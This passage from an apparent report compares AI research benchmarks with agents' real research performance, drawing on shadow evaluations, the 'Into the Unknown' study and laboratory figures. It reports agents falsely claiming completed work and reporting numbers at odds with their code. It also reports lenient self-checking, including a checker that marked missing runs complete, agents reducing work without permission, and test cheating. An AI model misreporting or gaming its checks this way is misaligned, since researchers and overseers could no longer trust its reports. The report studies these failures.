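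The lesson about memory probably carries over, but in a weaker form. An agent on an eight-hour machine learning task can also produce more text than its context window holds, and the problem grows in projects that last several days. If the scaffold discards the agent's reason for rejecting an idea, the agent may spend another hour on that idea. But it can still reread its code and training logs on disk, so it should lose less than a model that has to relearn a game after every move.

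## Uncontaminated questions without a clean target

An agent working on the fifty-changes task can always tell whether it is making progress, because the scorer reports the loss. Two studies from 2026 gave agents research questions with no public answer and no comparable number to lower. The agents could use the web and had far more time than most tests allow. If low scores came mainly from missing literature and short time limits, these agents should have done well.

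### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the agent works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up their findings, and few people could judge its work better than researchers who have spent months on the same question.

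Other evaluators of open-ended AI research have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

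Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to build an alarm for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data and become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The alarm had to go off when accuracy fell, stay silent when the differences were harmless, and work without the correct answers.

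Neither question has a set score for an agent to improve. To answer the persona question, for example, an agent has to choose which traits to study, find a way to measure them and decide what would count as controlling a trait.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for graphics processors and unrestricted web access. Each could also hand work to subagents, further copies of the model, and one subagent acted as a conference reviewer who saw only the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to get reviews from three external AI tools. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

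The authors rejected both papers.

| | Persona question | TabPFN question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without technical help, except with one bug in OpenClaw. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed by Kirgis and colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

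The agents' first ideas were also good. Both reviewers found them similar to their own early approaches. The persona agent also found that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully more broadly, a small discovery that interested its reviewer.

### Where the research went wrong

The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that an alarm gains nothing from looking inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so he accepted that part of the result. He objected to the agent concluding from a few signals that none could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

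Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The first was poor judgment about what makes research good enough. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that were mostly artificial or hand-picked, and presented weak negative results as findings.

The agents also responded to criticism without creativity, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews listed many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones, and they trusted the most lenient external tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, too much.

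The third failure was that neither agent backtracked. They reran experiments and added checks but never abandoned their approaches and started again, although either could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the earlier attempts.

The agents also managed their resources badly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of model time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

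Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also ignored rules about exploration time that they had acknowledged at the start.

The collaborators disagree about whether the underlying cause is a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of a first conclusion. In either case, the agents had feedback, but it was harder to act on than a falling loss. When a reviewer complains that the traits look hand-picked, the agent still has to work out what to try next, and answering the complaint may require a new experimental design.

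To find out whether the failures were specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Unlike Opus 4.8, Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale up a solution. It found a dataset in which the data had really changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly made artificial changes. But like Opus 4.8, it ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result and no new contribution. The published author reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so there is no grade to compare.

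### Objections to the grades

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the runs, the median collaborator gave the agent a 30% chance of writing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept. If that had been the true chance on each question, and the two outcomes were independent, the agent would still have failed twice with probability

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

or 49%. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence against the 30% estimate. It is more telling that the grades were so low and that the same failures appeared in both runs, in two earlier pilot runs and in the repeat with Sol. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other kinds of AI research, such as incremental questions that need less creativity.

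The reviewers were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they are coauthors of the study. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, commented in an aside that the AI's paper misses the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. His formal criticisms don't depend on that opinion. For example, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was. The AI reviewers, which had not seen the original papers, raised similar objections. Kirgis and colleagues have published the persona agent's paper and logs so that other experts can judge them.

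A human control would have helped more. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw, and METR could adjust for this. Kirgis and colleagues have no grades for a paper that a human wrote in six days on either question, and a good researcher might also fail to produce an acceptable paper in that time. They reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, that each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than to their number. This is good reason to think that these agents would have failed even with more time, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better in six days.

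The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent into writing up a negative result. A researcher could have reported that nothing was ready to publish. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that a person would have changed course while there was still time. They had granted the sixth day as an extension because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below acceptance.

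Many of the objections concern the scaffold. The bug in OpenClaw crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models, and after each crash the agent restarted from its project files and lost some of its accumulated context. The TabPFN run crashed 14 times and the persona run five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered, because both runs failed in the same ways. The run with more crashes got the lower grade, but with only two runs that could easily be chance.

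Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, mentions an expert who thought that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems. That is plausible for the missed page limits and forgotten rules, which a scaffold could check automatically, but less plausible for the choice of experiments. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 revise the scaffold to prevent the failures they had seen, but the model made broad changes based on a single run and left the main problems in place.

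The study also did not include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic deliberately limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues were still seeking access for a fair test. They plan to test Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers.

Some members of the core team are known for the view that runaway AI self-improvement is not imminent, and they say this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They brought in collaborators with other views, recorded predictions in advance and published their disagreements. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, write in their essay about the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of future evaluations. The advance predictions offer some reassurance, because the study found the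 agents better at engineering than most of the collaborators had expected.

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

In October 2026, a separate team tested many more agents on open problems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists chose directions that, as far as they knew, were unpublished and would be worth publishing if done well. They also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet.

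The resulting 15 problems are mostly outside machine learning. Three are in scientific machine learning, and several others use machine learning to model molecules or materials. The rest are in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. About half of the problems have no single number to improve. One is to find out how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, so the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question.

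The two studies remove different artificial features.

| | Fifty-changes task | Shadow evaluation | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| How the agent can judge success | By a number, within minutes | By its own judgment and AI reviews | By a written list of conditions |
| Starting material | A working program | The question and some background | The original paper, its code and its data |
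| Web access | None | Open | Open |
| Time limit | Eight hours | Six days | None |
| Existing solution | The test maker's | The authors' unpublished paper | None |

Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. For six problems, the agents had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, Lee and colleagues relaunched it up to five times to check its work, unless it judged the submission complete.

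A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity means the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. Completeness means it includes all the required files and records. Sufficiency means the result meets the standard the scientist set. An AI judge, running on GPT-6 Astra, checked each condition with a list of specific questions. The agents knew all the requirements in advance.

No submission met all three conditions. None was sufficient, only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity condition. The agents still differed widely in the share of individual items they passed. The last column combines the completeness and sufficiency items.

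| Model | Passed the integrity check | Integrity items passed | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
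| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely claimed completed work. Some of this may have been carelessness rather than deceit. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four types of method under two settings, but its program scheduled them under only one. Fable 5 then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

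Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall, or settled for a weaker solution, instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the work without permission. Kirgis and colleagues had found similar behaviour with other tasks and mostly other models. Lee and colleagues knew of that study and may have looked for such behaviour, so their result is not fully independent confirmation.

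### A very strict standard

The score of zero makes the agents look more uniformly bad than they are. To meet a condition, a submission has to get the highest rating on every item. Suppose there are 20 items and an agent passes each one independently with probability 0.84, which is close to Astra's rate. The chance that it passes all of them is

0.84^20 = 0.03

or 3%, so it would most likely fail on all 15 problems. With a rate of 0.95 per item, it would pass all 20 about 36% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items for each condition, Astra met the integrity condition on 13 problems, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four.

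Some of the items are also stricter than ordinary research standards. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan from before the final experiments, were missing or inadequate. A scientist can write a good paper without such a plan, but the instructions asked for these records, so leaving them out is still a failure to follow instructions.

Sufficiency is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that nobody has solved these problems. One task is to choose where an automated experiment should take its next measurement. The best outcome requires a new method that matches the accuracy of two older ones with at most half the measurements on at least four of five test functions. Perhaps no method can do that, in which case even an excellent researcher would fail. The judge found missed scientific targets in 83 submissions. It found none in the other 52, but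 each of those 52 failed some other item. Since no people attempted the problems under the same rules, it is unclear how many human follow-ups would have passed.

Astra's lead on integrity should be treated with some caution because Astra also judged the papers, and a model may be lenient towards work that resembles its own. Lee and colleagues checked the judge against the scientists, who read anonymous papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol but none by Astra. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Its items covered 94% of the major weaknesses that the scientists listed, and it agreed with them on 83% of those. On quality and impact, the figures fell to 75% and 64%.

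Because this comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it can show that the judge misses faults, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge finds faults where a scientist would see none. The agreement on goals therefore supports the score of zero less than it seems to.

Astra judged 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for a judge built on Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues chose Astra as the judge for its consistency, but a consistent judge can still be biased. There is no sign that Astra favoured all of OpenAI's models, since it passed Opus 5.5 on slightly more integrity items than it passed Sol on.

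The integrity results also seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had misrepresented its experiments to make a better story. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 problems and on nine of them falsely claimed to have completed work. The results differ partly because Lee and colleagues count any mismatch between a paper and its code, whatever the reason. Nguyen noticed a similar mismatch in the TabPFN paper, whose main text and appendix described different versions of the alarm. Supervision may also have mattered, since Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the final draft.

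### Which explanations remain

The agents had web access, so missing literature can't explain these failures, and their literature reviews impressed both original authors. But the agents made little use of what they read, since their persona paper cited only 16 works, compared with 52 in the authors' own paper.

A lack of time can't explain the failures either, because the agents stopped by themselves. Both Opus agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with hours to spare. In *Into the Unknown*, Sol had no time limit and finished in a median of 2.9 hours. Lee and colleagues also found that longer runs by the same agent were no better than shorter ones, though harder problems may take longer, which could hide a benefit from extra work.

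Missing context is still a partial explanation. Nguyen already knew that certain signals do not work, while the TabPFN agent had to find this out. But that took only a few of its 144 hours, and it then gave up on finding better signals. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents started with the original code and data, a detailed description of the task, and the conditions for success, which is more context than many new members of a research group get.

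The agents mostly failed after they had a working setup and some results, when they had to decide whether an experiment was a fair test, whether a negative result justified giving up, and whether the work was finished. On the fifty-changes task, agents can rely on the scorer for most of these decisions. An agent with the same weaknesses could do well there, so a high score would overestimate these agents' ability to do open-ended research.

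Such a test would not necessarily overestimate the agents' engineering, and a high engineering score may well be accurate. The agents in the shadow evaluations set up machines, repaired faults and ran large numbers of experiments over several days, which is at least as demanding as the engineering in most contamination-proof tasks.

*Into the Unknown* limits that conclusion. When a program measures the loss itself, an agent's score doesn't depend on whether it describes its experiments accurately. In a real project, colleagues rely on those descriptions, so an engineer whose reports often disagree with the code is much less useful than one who reports accurately, even if both reach the same loss. A test score can therefore be about right for engineering that a program checks and too high for engineering that others have to take on trust.

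Neither study measures how large the overestimate is. A grade of 2 out of 6 does not mean that an agent performed a third as well as a good researcher, and no agent attempted matched versions of the same problems with and without a clean target. Even the shadow evaluations may overestimate ability, because they supplied a question that experienced researchers had chosen and found worth a paper. An agent working alone would have to find such a question itself.

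Kirgis and colleagues also point out that AI might accelerate AI research without mastering open-ended questions. Much progress could come from improving things that are easy to measure, such as training speed. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring quick gains of this kind but doubt they would add up to explosive progress. If those gains did add up, a forecaster could learn more from a test with a clean target than from a conference reviewer's verdict.

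## Test scores against work inside AI laboratories

Agents in AI laboratories seldom work alone. Researchers choose the problem, answer the agent's questions and check its work, so an agent that could never finish a project unaided may still contribute a lot. A laboratory that wants to know how much an agent will speed up its research therefore needs to measure the agent's contribution to a team rather than its ability to work alone.

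AI agents are now part of routine work at leading AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) describes staff who delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some who delegate all their coding. It is harder to measure what this achieves, because public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the figures below are the companies' own.

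### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, making it as fast as possible without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. Like the fifty-changes task, the task has a clear goal and an automatic scorer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

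Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so this result does not mean that Claude could train Anthropic's next model 52 times as fast. If engineers had already made a training program 40 times as fast as a naive version, an agent that made it 52 times as fast as the naive version would have improved it by a factor of 52 / 40, or 1.3. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code.

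Agents are also much better at some research tasks than at others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. A test of optimisation tasks would therefore overestimate how much an agent can contribute to a project that is mostly debugging.

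### From one step to a whole project

Even if an agent did make one step of a real project 52 times as fast, the project as a whole might speed up only a little. If a step takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If the step is 30% of the work, the result is

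1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 52) = 1.42

A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 71. The steps the agent doesn't speed up still take 70 days, so even an agent that worked instantly would save only about one more day.

| Speed-up of the step | Step is 30% of the work | Step is 60% | Step is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 6 times | 1.33 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 52 times | 1.42 | 2.43 | 8.5 |

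In the first column, a 17-fold rise in the test result, from 3 to 52, speeds up the project by only another 13%. An agent that makes 60% of the work 6 times as fast is more useful than one that makes 30% of it 52 times as fast. A test of a single step can't measure what share of the work an agent speeds up.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever now takes less time. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa discusses the figure in a post that gives his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree. A reader's comment on the post supposes that coding used to take half of an engineer's time and that every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding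 could then at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of the time.

More likely, engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic gives exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up as examples. Such work has some value, but probably less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

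People's time is also becoming a bottleneck. Anthropic says that engineers can no longer review code as quickly as Claude writes it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input. If so, an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only about a fifth. But researchers can run several sessions at once, so not all of the waiting is wasted.

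### How much faster research is going

Anthropic's measures give smaller numbers the more directly they measure research progress. The measures have different starting points, so the factors in this table are only loosely comparable.

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the training code in the test, April 2026 | 52 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 | Anthropic |
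| Staff output with AI compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
| Pace of model improvement, October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 | METR |

Anthropic expects that the staff's estimate was somewhat too high. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions and objects that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no.

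In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). From August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. It published its assessment on 5 November. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

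METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If AI and the other causes multiply in their effects, AI alone contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

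By Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 1.7 times could come from doing 42% of the work 52 times faster, or from doing 90% of it only 1.8 times faster. The second is closer to what METR describes, since the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life".

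METR's estimate relies partly on test scores, which is an important weakness in a check on those scores. It covers improvement on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. If AI mostly speeds up progress on the abilities benchmarks measure, the overall gain is smaller than these ratios suggest. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgment to an unusual degree, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

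### Agents with a researcher at hand

So far, comparing test scores with work inside AI laboratories suggests that the tests overestimate AI research ability. But they can also underestimate how useful an agent is, because a researcher working with it can supply context, goals and judgment that a test does not provide.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. Most contamination-proof tasks are also well defined, so their scores should predict this kind of work better than they predict independent research.

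In OpenAI's data over six months, however, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these interventions were necessary, but a test that forbids intervention would count some of these successes as failures.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a little help can make. A task takes a researcher six hours. If they give it to an agent, they spend half an hour on instructions and checking. The agent succeeds 30% of the time on its own and 60% of the time if the researcher spends another half hour helping. When the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task.

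| | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 6 hours | 1 |
| Agent without help | 0.5 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.7 hours | 1.3 |
| Agent with help | 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 hours | 1.8 |

An agent that fails 70% of the tasks in a test could therefore let a researcher complete almost 80% more of them. The example assumes that the researcher's check catches every failure. This is optimistic, because code that passes its tests often has faults that a maintainer would reject. An undetected wrong result that misdirects a week of work wastes more time than several successes save.

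Context may matter just as much. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. A company is likely to publish its best examples, but this one shows that an agent can succeed at difficult debugging when it can examine the real system, even though models do badly on debugging tests.

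Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. It counted a session as a success if a Claude judge decided that Claude had clearly done the task without corrections. Staff choose which tasks to give Claude and probably keep some that they expect it to fail, so this result doesn't show that tests understate its ability. OpenAI's success rates have a similar problem because they exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes. Both laboratories' data may therefore overrepresent the kind of clear, checkable work that tests contain.

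Judgment is harder to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worthwhile and what to conclude from the results. Anthropic tested part of this ability on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier.

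Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one moment in five is a wrong turn, Mythos Preview would have the better idea in about

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29%

of all moments. A researcher who always followed its advice would probably do worse, but one who could tell when the advice was good would do better than either alone. Tests of agents that work alone miss this benefit.

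### How much of the work Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The estimate uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (fully autonomous work). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The estimate put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or 4, and none at level 5.

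Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records, such as messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude instance assigned the level.

Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its staff. Globaia reports that the two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so people find the scale hard to apply too. Agreement within one level is not very reassuring, because one level separates "collaborates" from "leads". If a quarter of the work rated as led by Claude belonged one level lower, and no errors went the other way, the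 true share of work led by Claude would be about 20%.

Anthropic's monthly figures from March to August were 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. The upward trend is more convincing than the individual figures, because random rating errors are unlikely to produce such a steady rise, but a consistent bias could make every figure too high or too low.

Even if AI leads a quarter of the work, it doesn't necessarily make a quarter of the progress. According to Globaia's summary of Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, AI already leads on writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, how to divide the computing power and what to release. Contamination-proof tests mostly cover the first group. They may be a good guide to which tasks a laboratory can hand over next, but they provide little information about the decisions people still make.

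How much work agents do is an even poorer guide to progress. OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total output would have been 4.1 times the human output in August and 6.7 times in November. OpenAI does not claim this, and it expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than such figures.

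### METR's developer trial

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR measured how much AI tools helped experienced open-source developers, rather than relying on the developers' impressions. It compared how long they took to complete tasks with and without the tools. The AI models of early 2025 slowed them down, although models of that generation could already do about half the hour-long tasks in METR's own tests. At that time, good test scores did not mean faster work, at least for developers who knew their projects well.

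That finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says newer data suggest a material acceleration. However, METR no longer trusts the size of the measured effect, because some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. For example, if AI makes half of a developer's work 3 times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, the work as a whole becomes about 1.7 times as fast. If the developer withholds the first half, the trial measures a speedup of only 1.2 times.

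Working on several tasks at once distorts the result in the same direction. If a developer uses agents to do three one-hour tasks side by side and finishes them all after two hours, each task appears to have taken two hours instead of one, even though the developer did three hours' work in two. METR is therefore changing its method and looking at other evidence, such as records of agents' coding sessions.

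### Whether the methods work on larger models

A speed-up matters little if the results are useless outside the test. Laboratories test most ideas on small models because large training runs are expensive, so a method that performs best on a small model still has to work on a large one.

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, published in April 2026, is a rare case in which agents' findings had to pass this further test. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out the stronger model's abilities. The score measures what share of the gap this supervision closes between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.

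Anthropic reports that two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments. Anthropic also says the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

The 97% score therefore overstates what the agents contributed to Anthropic's real models. Researchers' methods also often fail on larger models, and there is no way to tell whether the agents' ideas transfer worse than the two researchers' ideas without giving both the same test. However, agents that try many variants against one scorer have more chances to find a method that happens to suit the small models.

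Suppose that agents find ten promising methods for every one that a researcher finds, but only one in ten of the agents' methods works on a large model, compared with one in two of the researcher's. The agents still find twice as many working methods, but the laboratory needs ten large training runs on average to identify each one, compared with two for each of the researcher's. If it has enough computing power for only ten large runs, it would get about one working method from testing the agents' ideas and five from testing researchers' ideas. OpenAI already describes computing power as a limit on progress and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

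## How the balance may shift as models improve

The hypothetical agent that scored 60% on a contamination-proof test finished 18% of open projects. Suppose its developers first improve only its engineering. It then completes 99% of the engineering in open projects and 95% in the test, where it still lacks the project's notes and earlier code. In a later version, they also raise its scores for choice of direction and judgment to 0.8 each.

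| | Direction | Judgment | Test score | Open projects finished | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 18% | 3.3 |
| Better engineering | 0.5 | 0.4 | 95% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Better direction and judgment too | 0.8 | 0.8 | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |

Better engineering adds 35 points to the test score but only 2 points to open-ended success. An agent with this level of direction and judgment can finish at most 20% of projects (0.5 × 0.4), however well it programs. The missing context used to cut the test score by a third but now cuts it by only 4%, so it hardly offsets the inflation.

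The later version finishes three times as many projects, but its test score stays the same. The overestimate falls from 75 points to 32.

These figures assume the stages are independent. Without that assumption, the second agent could finish at most 40% of projects and the third at least 59%, so the gap would still narrow. It would close only when direction and judgment both reached about 0.98.

### Which distortions should grow or shrink

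The other distortions need not all move in the same direction, and evaluators have followed few of them across several generations of models.

| Feature of the test | Effect on scores today | Likely change | Repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rules | Lowers them | Shrinks | ARC-AGI-3, on puzzles only |
| Withheld literature | Small | Stays small for new models | None |
| Missing context | Lowers them | May grow before it shrinks | None |
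| Baselines from newcomers | Raises them relative to established researchers | None, since it depends on the people | None |
| Fixed metric | Raises them | Grows if training favours checkable work | METR's study of maintainers, with weak evidence of a widening gap |
| Exploitable scorer | Raises them if nobody notices | Depends on training and detection | METR's checks for cheating, on changing models and tasks |
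| Short time limit | Raises them | Shrinks if agents correct their own mistakes | Too few long tasks |
| Guaranteed solution | Raises them | Shrinks only in part | None |
| Supplied question and judgment | Raises them | Shrinks if judgment catches up | One test of 19 models, too small to show a trend |

The case for unfamiliar rules is the clearest, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold rose from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months.

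As models improve, missing context may at first cause tests to understate their engineering ability more. An agent that can't use a project's notes loses nothing when a test withholds them. Suppose it completes 60% of the tasks with or without the notes, while a better agent completes 70% without them and 90% with them. The test is accurate for the first agent but understates the second agent's engineering ability by 20 percentage points. This gap shrinks only when agents can work out for themselves what the notes contain.

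The effect of short time limits depends on how well agents catch their own mistakes. If the agent in the earlier example caught 99% of its mistakes instead of 90%, it would complete 99.8% of eight-hour tasks and 95% of 200-hour projects, so its results on the short tasks would be a good guide to its results on the long projects.

Part of the inflation from guaranteed solutions would remain even for a perfect agent, because real research also includes problems that have no solution.

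More cheating could raise or lower scores, depending on whether evaluators catch it. Newer models don't always cheat more. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* than several older models.

### Training on tasks like the test

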